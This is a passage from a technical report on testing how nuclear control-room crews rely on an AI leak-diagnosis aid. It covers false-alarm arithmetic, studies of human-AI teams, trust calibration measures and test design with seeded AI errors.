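|---|---|
| The barriers stay in service | Crews do not block them because of a wrong diagnosis |
| The crew performs the actions that no automatic system covers | Crews still isolate the right steam generator in time after the aid misleads them |
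| The plant can manage without the AI | Crews can take over when the aid stops working partway through an event |
| The plant seldom needs its barriers | The aid does not lead crews to shut down the reactor over harmless faults |

The third assumption needs testing more than once. Crews who take part in a validation before the aid enters service have years of experience without it, so they will probably cope well when it fails. The same crews could do worse after two years of daily use, and new operators may never have diagnosed a leak without the aid. The utility would have to repeat the trial without the AI periodically and give operators regular practice working without it.

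## Whether an accurate AI makes a better crew

Component tests of an AI's accuracy are far cheaper than crew trials, and they sometimes predict, at least roughly, how well a crew performs with the AI. But an accurate aid can also leave operators finding fewer faults than they would have found alone, and simple arithmetic explains why.

### How a good detector can make a crew worse

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from a real plant. A detector repeatedly checks some equipment, and a fault is present in one check out of 200. The detector flags 95% of the faults, which is its sensitivity, and raises a false alarm in 5% of the checks where nothing is wrong. Over 20,000 checks, the results would be:

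| | Fault present | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 995 | 1,090 |
| No alert | 5 | 18,905 | 18,910 |
| Total | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,090 alerts, or about 9%, are right. The detector is right in 95% of all checks, but one that never raised an alert would be right in 99.5%.

Suppose that operators without the detector find 80% of faults. With it, they have seen so many false alarms that they act on only 70% of the true alerts. They have also come to rely on it to watch the equipment, so they find only 10% of the faults it misses. The share of faults that they find with the detector is:

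F = s × a + (1 − s) × m = (0.95 × 0.70) + (0.05 × 0.10) = 0.67

Here s is the detector's sensitivity, a is the share of true alerts that operators act on, and m is the share of missed faults that they find for themselves. They find 67 of the 100 faults with the detector and would have found 80 without it. Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matters:

| Change to the example | Faults found |
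|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| The detector flags 99% of faults | 69% |
| Operators find half of the faults that the detector misses | 69% |
| Operators act on 90% of true alerts | 86% |
| Operators later find half of the faults whose alerts they dismissed | 81% |

The result is limited mainly by operators acting on only 70% of true alerts. Even if the detector flagged every fault, they would catch only 70% of them. They need to act on about 84% of true alerts to match what they achieved alone. The false alarm rate does not appear in the formula, but it probably has a large effect on a. If false alarms fell from 5% to 0.5%, about half of the alerts would be right, and operators would have much more reason to act on them.

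The last row of the table shows that the original result depends on assuming that an operator who dismisses a true alert never finds the fault in any other way. This is pessimistic, since levels and pressures keep changing and other alarms may follow. If operators later find half of these faults, the detector becomes slightly helpful. The 10% may mean that operators have stopped looking, or that the detector misses the same obscure faults that people would have missed anyway, in which case it has not made the operators any worse at finding faults.

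One fault in 200 checks overstates how often serious events happen. With hourly checks, that rate would mean a fault about every eight days, which might be realistic for drifting sensors but not for broken steam generator tubes. Because broken tubes are rarer, an even smaller share of the alerts about them would be right.

### An AI aid in a simulated formaldehyde plant

A European research project has tested an AI aid on people running a simulated chemical plant. The plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and has 80 alarms. As Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, explain, 92 volunteers took part, in four groups of 23. Each group had more support than the one before:

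| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Not ranked | Paper | No |
| Ranked alarms | Ranked by colour | Paper | No |
| On-screen procedures | Ranked by colour | On screen | No |
| AI aid | Ranked by colour | On screen | Yes |

The volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few university staff. Each had an hour of training and then dealt with three events lasting 15 to 18 minutes each. In the easiest, the automatic control of a tank's pressure failed and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the next, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start. In the hardest, the cooling system had a fault that nobody could repair from the control room, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes during a flood of alarms.

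The AI aid identified the fault, often before any alarm sounded, and gave a shortened list of steps. A probabilistic model, built from the plant's physical equations, made the diagnosis and gave a safe range for the valve or pump setting. A reinforcement learning model then calculated an exact setting, which the screen showed only if it fell within that range.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, compared each group with the next, using data from 87 participants. Comparing the AI group with the on-screen group isolates the effect of adding the AI:

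| Measure | Pressure control fault | Nitrogen supply fault | Cooling fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | Shorter with AI | Shorter with AI | No significant difference |
| Time to recover | Shorter with AI | Shorter with AI | Not measured |
| Number of alarms | Fewer with AI | Fewer with AI | No significant difference |
| Consequences for the plant | No significant difference | Better with AI | No significant difference |
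| Error rate | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The improvements in speed were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The error rate depended on whether participants stabilized the tank pressure without a shutdown, or kept the reactor below its upper temperature alarm. Nearly everyone succeeded in the easiest event, so the AI could hardly lower the error rate there. The hardest event left plenty of room for improvement, but the AI made no clear difference.

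That experiment could have missed a substantial benefit or harm from the AI. With 21 people in each group and about a third of them succeeding, the uncertainty in the difference in success rates is nearly 30 percentage points in either direction.

Amazu and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success, and for the cooling fault the models disagree:

| Model | Baseline | Ranked alarms | On-screen procedures | AI aid |
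|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The logistic regression ranks the AI group third, while the Bayesian network ranks it first. The regression appears to treat the four groups as steps on a single scale with one coefficient, which pushes its estimates towards a steady rise or fall regardless of how each group performed. The Bayesian network can estimate each group separately, so its ranking is probably more informative, although it is based on the same small groups.

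Ranking the alarms by colour reduced failures during the cooling fault (p = 0.034), the only significant difference in error rate. This too is weak evidence, because the researchers made about 30 comparisons for each pair of groups, and one or two would reach the usual 5% threshold by chance. Still, a utility considering buying an AI aid might first check whether its existing alarms are well organised.

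### Less frustration, and perhaps less awareness

Three companion papers compare the AI group with the on-screen group on workload and awareness. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, found that people with the AI felt less frustrated. They concluded that the aid reduced workload, but the groups did not differ significantly in their overall scores on the workload questionnaire or in their ratings for mental demand, time pressure or effort.

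The eye-tracking evidence is more favourable. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) found that, among 41 participants, pupils were 5% to 9% smaller in the AI group (p = 0.003), which they interpret as a sign of lower mental load. Pulse, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly. But pupils also respond to brightness, and the AI group looked at a different part of the screen during alarms. Smaller pupils might even mean participants were paying less attention to the plant.

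That possibility matters because the same project found signs of lower situation awareness with the AI. The AI group scored significantly worse when researchers questioned participants during the events, although participants' own ratings of their awareness did not differ significantly. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on the aid, and that those who worked through the full procedures came to understand the situation better.

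Differences in the questions may also explain the AI group's lower score. In the list that Amazu and colleagues published, participants had to say which alarm needed checking first and why it had gone off. In the version for people with the AI, they had to say what the AI's message was about and whether its suggestion was clear. If the researchers used these versions as written, the groups took different tests, and the lower score may be a poor measure of how well the AI group understood the plant.

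Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, averaged the results over all three events and found that recovery and consequences were nearly the same with and without the AI. They also report better "overall performance" without it, even though they graded overall performance by recovery time and the AI group recovered faster. The paper is exploratory, and this result is too hard to reconcile with the rest of the data to count for or against the AI.

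Another finding from Abbas and colleagues is more relevant to the detector example. Within the AI group, people whose settings were further from the AI's suggestions took longer to stabilize the plant. Good advice may have helped those who followed it, but people already in difficulty may also have stopped following it.

Not every participant who was offered the AI used it. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*, report that many participants preferred the on-screen procedures, and that some turned to the AI only when time was short. Several did not immediately notice its suggestions, and others skipped crucial steps while using it. The group comparison therefore measures the effect of offering people an AI, which could be smaller than the effect of using one. A plant would face the same problem, which makes the result more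 realistic.

In other respects the conditions favoured the AI. Its developers built its models around the three test events, including one model specifically for the cooling fault. The experiment included no deliberate AI errors, so it cannot show how people would have responded to a confident wrong answer. Each participant also worked alone, apart from contact with a supervisor, so no colleague could question a bad decision or add to the confusion.

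The faster work at least fits an earlier result. Abbas and colleagues describe a study in which 32 graduate students used software that helped them choose the right procedure for an abnormal event at a nuclear plant. The software cut both errors and decision time by 25%. But choosing a procedure is only part of handling an event, and these participants were students too.

### Licensed operators and the lumberjack effect

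Experiments with professional operators are rarer, and many of the best known come from the Halden project. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), lists seven studies of automation there and elsewhere between 1997 and 2004, most of them in Halden's simulator. In the subtitle, they call the work a "road to disillusionment". They had become disillusioned with the idea that a system's degree of automation can predict how well people will work with it.

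The degree of automation is how much of a task the automation takes over. It is low for software that only displays a trend, higher for software that recommends an action, and higher still for software that carries out the action. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, reports that a meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while everything works. When the automation fails, however, people who had more of it do worse, because they have lost track of the situation. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

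If the lumberjack effect held in control rooms, designers could expect an aid that recommends isolating steam generator A to speed up routine work more than one that only displays the water levels, but to do more damage when it was wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested these predictions with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator and did not find the trade-off.

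Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test, citing features of its simulation, measures and results. Their objection has merit, because a study can fail to find an effect for many reasons. The levels of automation may have been too similar, the failure too easy to handle, or the crews too few. Professional operators also differ in how they approach a problem, which makes any effect of the automation harder to detect. A Bayesian analysis could at least show how strongly the data favour no effect over an effect of the expected size.

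The evidence for the lumberjack effect comes largely from tasks simpler than running a reactor, and its supporters need to show that it extends to control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question why design guidance still relies on a model whose predictive value is in doubt. They seem right that designers should not use a general scale of automation to choose between two aids. But their result does not show that crews will cope when a particular aid fails.

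In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. studied a complex control environment outside the nuclear industry and found that perceived workload fell as automation increased, during both normal and disrupted operation. Performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. This supports the favourable half of the lumberjack effect. It provides less evidence about the other half, because disrupted operation is not the same as a failure of the automation.

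The Halden slides also report an experiment that measured how well reactor operators, turbine operators, shift supervisors and field operators understood the process, with and without a handheld device. The device's effect depended heavily on the person's role (F(3, 32) = 9.26, effect size 0.46). The effect size means that the combination of role and device accounted for roughly 46% of the otherwise unexplained variation. An AI aid could similarly help the operator who reads its screen while leaving the supervisor less well informed, and a single score for the whole crew would not show this.

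### Whether showing the AI's workings helps

Designers often hope to prevent these losses through transparency, which means showing operators what the automation is doing and why. Suppose a tank leaks and an ordinary automatic controller opens a valve to keep the level steady. The level looks normal, so the operator may not suspect a leak until the valve is fully open. A display that shows the controller opening the valve reveals the problem earlier.

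Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, conclude that transparency may be a powerful remedy for such hidden effects when automation acts on individual components. They advise caution about extending the principle to agent-oriented automation, which works more like a member of the crew.

The leak-diagnosis aid is closer to an agent than to a valve controller. The reasons for a diagnosis may involve a dozen readings, their history and the aid's uncertainty about each, whereas an operator can see a valve's position at a glance. So the benefit of transparency is least certain for the kind of AI whose reasoning most needs explaining.

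Laboratory findings are more encouraging, but mixed. In simulated missions with uncrewed vehicles, people judged automated advice more accurately and quickly when the display gave more explanation. In a related experiment, showing the automation's confidence led people to accept less advice when confidence was low, but did not improve their decisions overall. In these tasks, people accepted or rejected one recommendation at a time, without a plant that kept changing as they read.

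### Better than people alone, worse than the better partner

The broadest laboratory evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Combinations tended to do better than either partner alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

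Supporters and critics of AI aids can both quote this meta-analysis because it makes two different comparisons. The comparison with people alone is usually the relevant one for a control room, since nobody proposes to let the leak aid run the plant without a crew. The other comparison matters if a utility wants the AI to act directly. If an operator wrongly overrules 5% of the correct answers from a 99% accurate AI, accuracy falls to about 94%, or to about 95% if the operator also catches all of the AI's mistakes.

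The AI in those experiments is now several years old, but a newer study shows a similar pattern. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two experiments with 705 people in total. In the first, participants sorted emails as legitimate or fraudulent. They got 76% right on their own and 81% right when they were given answers from an AI that was right 80% of the time, so they barely improved on the AI's performance.

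These results fit the formula from the detector example, with correct AI answers in place of true alerts. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time. To reach 81% overall, they must have been right about 87% of the time when it was correct:

(0.80 × 0.87) + (0.20 × 0.55) ≈ 0.81

Both rates are much higher than the 70% and 10% in the detector example, which is why the AI helped here. The task was also much more favorable to the AI. Half of the emails were fraudulent, so participants did not have to sort through a thousand false alarms to find a hundred real cases. They also received no feedback, so they had little chance to learn to distrust the AI.

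Showing which features of an email the AI had detected, such as time pressure or a request to reply, raised people's accuracy on its wrong answers from 55% to 68%. The gain was barely statistically significant, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Across both experiments, Bogani and colleagues found that such explanations helped only when people found the task difficult, could easily recognize the features and changed them to see the effect on the AI's answer. A supervisor might have time for that with a slow leak, but probably not with 15 minutes left to isolate a steam generator.

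### What carries over to a plant

The arithmetic of rare faults applies to any plant, because it depends only on how often faults occur and how often the detector is wrong. This is a good reason to ask any supplier for the number of false alarms per week as well as the percentage accuracy. The 70% and 10% are assumptions, and each plant has to find its own values.

Faster action is the most believable benefit for a real crew, at least for faults the aid's developers anticipated. An early warning and a short list of steps should save time for professionals as well as students, though the gain may be smaller for licensed operators because they already practise many of these events. The results for the cooling fault also make it risky to assume that saving time prevents failures.

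The laboratory percentages are poor guides to how a control room crew will perform, because crew members have instruments to check and colleagues who may disagree with them. Checking and disagreement could help a crew catch the AI's mistakes, or they could take up time the crew doesn't have. The Halden work leaves open which is more likely, but it shows that a pattern found in simple tasks can be absent when experts do realistic ones.

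A utility can use its own simulator to estimate the rates that matter. For the leak aid, it would need some runs in which the aid correctly reports a leak, some in which it misses one, and some with the same leaks but no aid. Crews should practice with the aid beforehand, with its usual number of false alarms. The established test does not require the runs without the aid, but the utility needs them to tell whether crews who find 85% of leaks with the aid would have found 75% or 95% without it.

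## Whether trust calibration can be measured before deployment

Operators' trust in an AI aid partly determines how many of its true alerts they act on and how many of the faults it misses they find themselves. Before installing an aid, a utility wants to know whether its crews will follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. A simulator test can give a useful answer if testers record what crews do as well as asking how they feel. It is harder to establish whether that answer will still hold after a year of use.

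### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, such as isolating a steam generator because the leak-diagnosis aid identified it as leaking. Trustworthiness is a property of the aid, and component tests measure it.

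Trust affects reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and operators' confidence in their own skill. An operator who distrusts the aid may still follow it because several alarms are sounding and there is no time to check. Another operator may trust the aid but never open its screen because a familiar gauge is nearer.

People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

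A trust questionnaire measures only people's attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice and argue that trust scores do not show whether people rely on the advice appropriately. What people say they will do is also a poor guide to what they will do. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, describes pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but who then shut it down in the simulator.

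*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that people accepted more wrong advice when their trust was high (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78) and rejected more right advice when it was low (−0.90 to −0.74). These results seem to support questionnaires, but the researchers pooled decisions from all users at each level of trust before calculating the correlations, which hides how much people with the same level of trust differ. The correlations therefore provide little evidence of how well one operator's rating predicts what that operator will do.

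### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as how closely trust matches a system's capabilities, and resolution as how much trust changes when those capabilities change. Specificity can be functional, which means trusting each function of a system on its own merits, or temporal, which means adjusting trust as conditions change.

Suppose the leak aid is right in 90% of cases when the radiation monitors work and 60% when they are frozen, and that a test includes equal numbers of each. Its average accuracy is 75%. An operator who expects it to be right 75% of the time in both conditions is calibrated on average, but trusts it too little when the monitors work and too much when they are frozen. With better resolution and temporal specificity, the operator would start checking more carefully as soon as the monitors froze. With better functional specificity, the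 operator would not assume that an aid that is good at finding leaks is equally good at estimating their size.

Testers can measure trust calibration by asking operators, once for each condition, how many of the next ten diagnoses they expect to be right. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) uses people's estimates of an AI's accuracy as an indirect measure of trust. Testers can compare these estimates directly with the aid's record, whereas they can't tell whether a trust rating of five out of seven is too high for an aid that is right 75% of the time.

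### Acting on alerts and relying on silence

An aid that monitors for leaks also influences operators when it shows nothing. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance with a warning system from reliance on it. Compliance means acting on an alert. Reliance, in Meyer's narrower sense, means taking no precautions while the system is silent.

In theory, compliance should depend only on how often alerts are right, and relying on silence should depend only on how often silence is right. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested this with 60 students who searched blurred images for the digit 3. In some blocks of trials, a red cue predicted that the digit was present or a green cue predicted that it was absent. In others, the students had no cues. For each situation, the researchers calculated how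 ready the students were to report a target:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of target images students correctly reported, F is the share of other images they wrongly reported, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A lower c means students reported targets more readily. Compliance is c without cues minus c after a red cue. Relying on silence is c after a green cue minus c without cues. A score of zero means the cue did not change c.

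Changing the accuracy of the green cues from 75% to 95% had no significant effect on compliance with the red ones, but the accuracy of the red cues did affect reliance on the green ones. Students relied on the green cues when 95% of red cues were right, but not at all when only 75% were, even though the green cues were then right 90% of the time.

False alarms from a leak aid might therefore lead operators to keep looking for leaks themselves. That would be partly welcome, but it would contradict the earlier detector example, which assumed that operators doubted the alerts but still left the detector to watch the equipment. However, the students had to judge every image anyway, so ignoring a green cue added no work. Operators with hundreds of readings can't inspect them all, and other work may stop them from watching even if they distrust the aid. Testers can find out how operators respond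 only by including both false alarms and missed faults.

### Three crews and forty diagnoses

Suppose three crews each work through the same 40 short cases with the leak aid, which is right in 30 and wrong in 10. A crew counts as accepting a diagnosis when it starts an action based on that diagnosis, such as shutting a valve.

| | Crew A | Crew B | Crew C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses accepted, out of 30 | 27 | 28 | 22 |
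| Wrong diagnoses accepted, out of 10 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Overall acceptance | 82.5% | 75% | 75% |
| Share of errors accepted | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.0 | 2.3 | −0.2 |

Overall acceptance is a poor measure of calibration because it doesn't show which diagnoses a crew accepted. Crew A accepts 60% of the aid's wrong diagnoses, although its overall acceptance looks close to the aid's 75% reliability, which suggests only slight overtrust. Crew C's overall acceptance matches the aid's reliability exactly, but the crew accepts wrong diagnoses slightly more readily than right ones.

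Discrimination, written d′, measures how well a crew tells right from wrong:

d′ = z(share of right diagnoses accepted) − z(share of wrong diagnoses accepted)

For crew A this is z(0.90) − z(0.60) = 1.28 − 0.25, or about 1.0. For crew B it is z(0.93) − z(0.20) = 1.50 + 0.84, or about 2.3. A crew that accepted right and wrong diagnoses equally often would score zero. If a crew accepts none of the wrong diagnoses, the formula gives infinity, so testers usually add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of cases, for both right and wrong diagnoses, before calculating.

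Ten errors are too few for a firm comparison. The 95% confidence interval for the share of errors that a crew accepts is 26% to 88% for crew A and 3% to 56% for crew B.

A high d′ also doesn't show that the aid helped. Crew B may reject wrong diagnoses because it diagnoses every leak itself. If it finds the right answer each time it rejects a wrong one, it ends with 36 right diagnoses out of 40. If it also gets 36 right without the aid, the aid hasn't improved its accuracy.

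Most experiments, including 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ask people to decide before they see the AI's advice and then let them change their minds. Researchers can then calculate how often people who were wrong switched to the AI's right answer, and how often people who were right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. In a control room, though, making a crew commit first could alter the behaviour that testers want to measure, since the review found that techniques that force people to think for themselves were among the few that helped. Separate runs without the aid are safer, unless crews will also have to decide first in service.

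### Acceptance criteria weighted by consequence

d′ treats all errors alike. Suppose testers give ten penalty points for accepting an error that could leave the broken steam generator open, three for one that wastes several minutes, and one for a harmless error. They also give one point for rejecting a right diagnosis.

Crew A accepted one serious error, one that wasted time and four harmless ones, and it rejected three correct diagnoses, for a total of 10 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 20 penalty points. Crew B accepted two errors, both serious, and rejected two correct diagnoses, for a total of 20 + 2 = 22. Crew B scores slightly worse despite its much higher d′.

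The weights are a matter of judgement, and a good total can hide a dangerous mistake. It would be better to set separate limits for serious outcomes and use the total to help explain them. Possible criteria for the leak aid are:

| What the crew does | Proposed limit | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on a wrong diagnosis and fails to isolate the right steam generator, and only that one, in time | Never | Pass/fail |
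| Fails to find a leak that the aid missed within the time the safety analysis allows | Never | Pass/fail |
| Shuts down the reactor because of a false alarm | At most one false alarm in 20 | Pass/fail |
| Rejects a right diagnosis | At most one in ten, with no loss of time compared with unaided runs | Diagnostic |
| Tells right diagnoses from wrong ones | d′ of at least 1.5 | Diagnostic |

The first limit allows a crew to believe a wrong diagnosis for a while, as long as it recovers in time. Requiring crews never to accept an error would be stricter than the plant needs and would reward them for ignoring the aid.

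### How to run the test

Forty full emergencies would take weeks, so most of the cases would have to be short. At about five minutes each, a crew could finish them in a morning on a simplified simulator. The full-scope simulator would then be for a few complete events, including the serious errors. A possible schedule for each crew is:

| Stage | What the crew does |
|---|---|
| Practice | Works with the aid until its acceptance and checking rates level off |
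| First unaided block | Diagnoses 10 cases without the aid |
| First aided block | Diagnoses 20 cases, of which the aid gets five wrong |
| Second unaided block | Diagnoses 10 new cases without the aid |
| Second aided block | Diagnoses 20 new cases, of which the aid gets five wrong |

The second unaided block separates the effect of the aid from the effect of practice. In the two less accurate conditions of the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, students' discrimination rose from 0.98 in the first unaided block to 1.41 in the second, and was 1.46 in the final block, with cues. Comparing only the first and last blocks would have credited the cues with improvement that came almost entirely from practice. Students would have scored 1.93 by following the cues blindly, so they trusted them too little.

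During practice, the aid should make errors about as often as it will in service, and crews should find out afterwards whether it was right. They should not get that feedback in the test blocks, because it would teach them how often the testers had made the aid fail. Liu, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, similarly gave no feedback on individual decisions in their main trials and did not reveal the AI's accuracy.

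Operators also need other work to do during the test. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that people monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this. A crew that only had to judge the aid's diagnoses would probably look more careful than it would on a busy shift.

Testers should ask operators to rate their trust in the aid and estimate its accuracy before practice, after practice and after each block, but not in the middle of a case, because the question might prompt the crew to doubt the aid. Testers can also ask operators how well they think they performed. *Trust in automation and meta-cognitive accuracy in NPP operating crews*, from the Halden project, suggests that operators whose trust doesn't match the automation's reliability may become worse at judging their own performance. If so, a crew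 that accepted six errors might sincerely report that it had checked everything.

Testers therefore have to observe operators' checking directly. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a simulated spacecraft life-support system that hid its tank levels, flow rates and trend graphs until the operator clicked on them. Each click opened a reading for ten seconds, so the log recorded which of the necessary readings people had opened before they accepted a diagnosis. Many control-room readings are always visible, so testers there would need to track operators' eyes or note which values they read aloud.

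Even a complete log can mislead, because operators may open a reading without taking it in. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave 88 engineering students a diagnosis aid for the same kind of system, and 11 followed the wrong diagnosis it gave at the end. Five of the 11 had opened every reading they needed to detect the error, but when questioned immediately afterwards, four of the five seemed largely unaware of what those readings had shown. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A short interview after selected cases would help reveal it.

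### How many errors to plant

At a realistic error rate of one in 20, the aid would make two errors in 40 cases on average. A crew that accepts half of all errors would have a one-in-four chance of rejecting both and appearing faultless. With ten errors, that chance falls to about one in 1,000.

But ten errors in 40 cases make the aid wrong five times as often as in service, and crews notice this. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, half of the students met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all of them met one at the end. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed the final wrong diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). The researchers had warned all the students that the aid was imperfect and told them always to check it, so experience seems to have had an effect that the warning did not.

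A single seeded error can remove much of the overtrust that testers are trying to measure. They should report each crew's response to its first error separately, because responses to later errors show how people behave once they know the aid can fail. The first error should come at a different point for each crew, and some blocks should contain no errors, so that crews can't guess when to be careful.

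Testers could instead mix the errors with more correct cases. Ten errors among 200 cases would match a 5% error rate, but at five minutes a case the test would take each crew nearly 17 hours. Ordinary practice followed by a shorter test takes less time, but the result will probably still make the crews look somewhat better than they are, because they will become more suspicious as the test goes on.

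The test needs enough errors of each kind to score missed faults and wrong diagnoses separately. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a process-control simulation. Some experienced faults that the diagnostic aid missed, while others were only told that failures might occur. Experiencing missed faults made people less likely to overlook later ones, but no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Good results on missed leaks are therefore weak evidence that a crew will reject a diagnosis that names the wrong steam generator.

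This research also suggests a remedy: a utility could show every operator a few convincing failures during training. The test crews should then receive the same training, because testing better-prepared crews would overstate how well other operators will do.

### How strong automation bias is

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid without enough checking, either by following its advice or by missing what it fails to flag. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one earlier experiment with the life-support simulation, and 75% did in another. Because the rates vary so widely, a utility can't apply a figure measured with one aid to another.

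Most of the larger studies come from medicine. According to Stein, clinicians in controlled studies changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases after receiving automated advice. In one large trial, accurate AI raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. When explanations were added to the biased AI, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, which was not a significant improvement over the biased AI alone.

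Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* reports a similar imbalance among 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses who monitored simulated patients remotely. More accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, but the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. A share of right answers can't fall by more than 100%, so this figure must depend on how the researchers scored decisions and should not be read as a failure rate.

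The display can also change how much people rely on an AI, even when the AI's accuracy stays the same. Liu and colleagues asked 32 people to choose the quickest of four coffee machines in a building within 20 seconds, using an AI that scored 0.75 on their accuracy scale. People accepted more bad suggestions with a headset view that showed the machines through the walls than with a flat map. With the map, their median accuracy was 0.88 both with and without the AI. With the headset view, it was 0.66 without the AI and 0.70 with it, still below the AI's own score. A calibration result therefore applies to an AI and its display together.

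Few of these participants resemble a reactor crew. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used novices. Expertise helps, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects experts and teams too, and that training and instructions can't prevent it. This is compatible with the life-support results, in which experiencing a failure made commission errors rarer but didn't eliminate them.

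Trials of computerized procedures come closer to plant work. The software checked plant readings and marked each step with a green tick if the condition was met and a red cross if not. At a training centre, unlicensed operators noticed the false crosses but missed the false ticks. In a follow-up at a plant's training simulator, the crew checked everything, as their training and the plant's written rules required. A strict working routine may protect a crew even if their trust is badly calibrated. But checking everything takes time, and the crew might have skipped some checks in a busier event.

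Research on trust in language models in nuclear plants has barely begun. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a review for Idaho National Laboratory, found 41 relevant human-factors papers and sorted them into four subjects: trustworthiness (21 papers), the AI's performance (nine), perceived risk (six) and operators' skill (five). It reports that nobody had yet studied how the particular risks of nuclear operation affect trust in language models.

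The review also borrows a formula in which a person's trust depends on their general readiness to trust and on how trustworthy the system seems to them in that context. Nobody knows the form of this relationship, so testers can't use it to predict trust. Yamani and colleagues also propose describing the model as a sum of six attributes, including safety, robustness, fairness and privacy. A simple sum is a poor fit for a leak aid, because good privacy can't make up for naming the wrong steam generator.

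Their planned experiments are more useful. One examines how colour-coding a language model's confidence affects people's behaviour, trust and eye movements. The team is also comparing university students with laboratory employees. This should show whether student results apply to people with more technical experience, although the employees may differ from a licensed crew.

### Changes over months of use

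The most serious objection to this testing is that trust changes. A crew that checks the aid carefully during a two-day trial may stop checking after a year in which the aid has nearly always been right. Stein warns that people grow used to a reliable system over months or years, and that a 95% accurate aid may do the most harm after its users have learned that they usually don't need to check it.

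The mechanism is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Stein writes about officials who review safety documents, and acknowledges that there is little operational experience with AI in that work. Raees and Papangelis say that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time.

The life-support experiment gives only partial support. Among students who saw no early failure, trust ratings rose over the first three half-hour blocks. An early failure lowered trust sharply, and it recovered slowly without reaching the other group's level. Yet the share of necessary readings that students opened did not change significantly from block to block, averaging 92.0% without an early failure and 97.4% with one. Of those who had never seen the aid fail, six out of 22 followed a wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, compared with three out of 22 after 20 correct ones. The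 difference was not significant and gives no sign of growing carelessness. However, two hours of use is weak evidence of how operators would behave over a year.

Real service could also make crews differ more from one another. If each crew receives one diagnosis a month and the aid is right 95% of the time, 54% of crews will see no error in the first year (0.95¹²). The rest will see at least one and may then check more carefully. An average for the whole plant would hide this split. Lee and See point out that reputation and gossip also affect trust, so one crew's trouble with the aid could make the next shift suspicious even if it has not seen an error itself.

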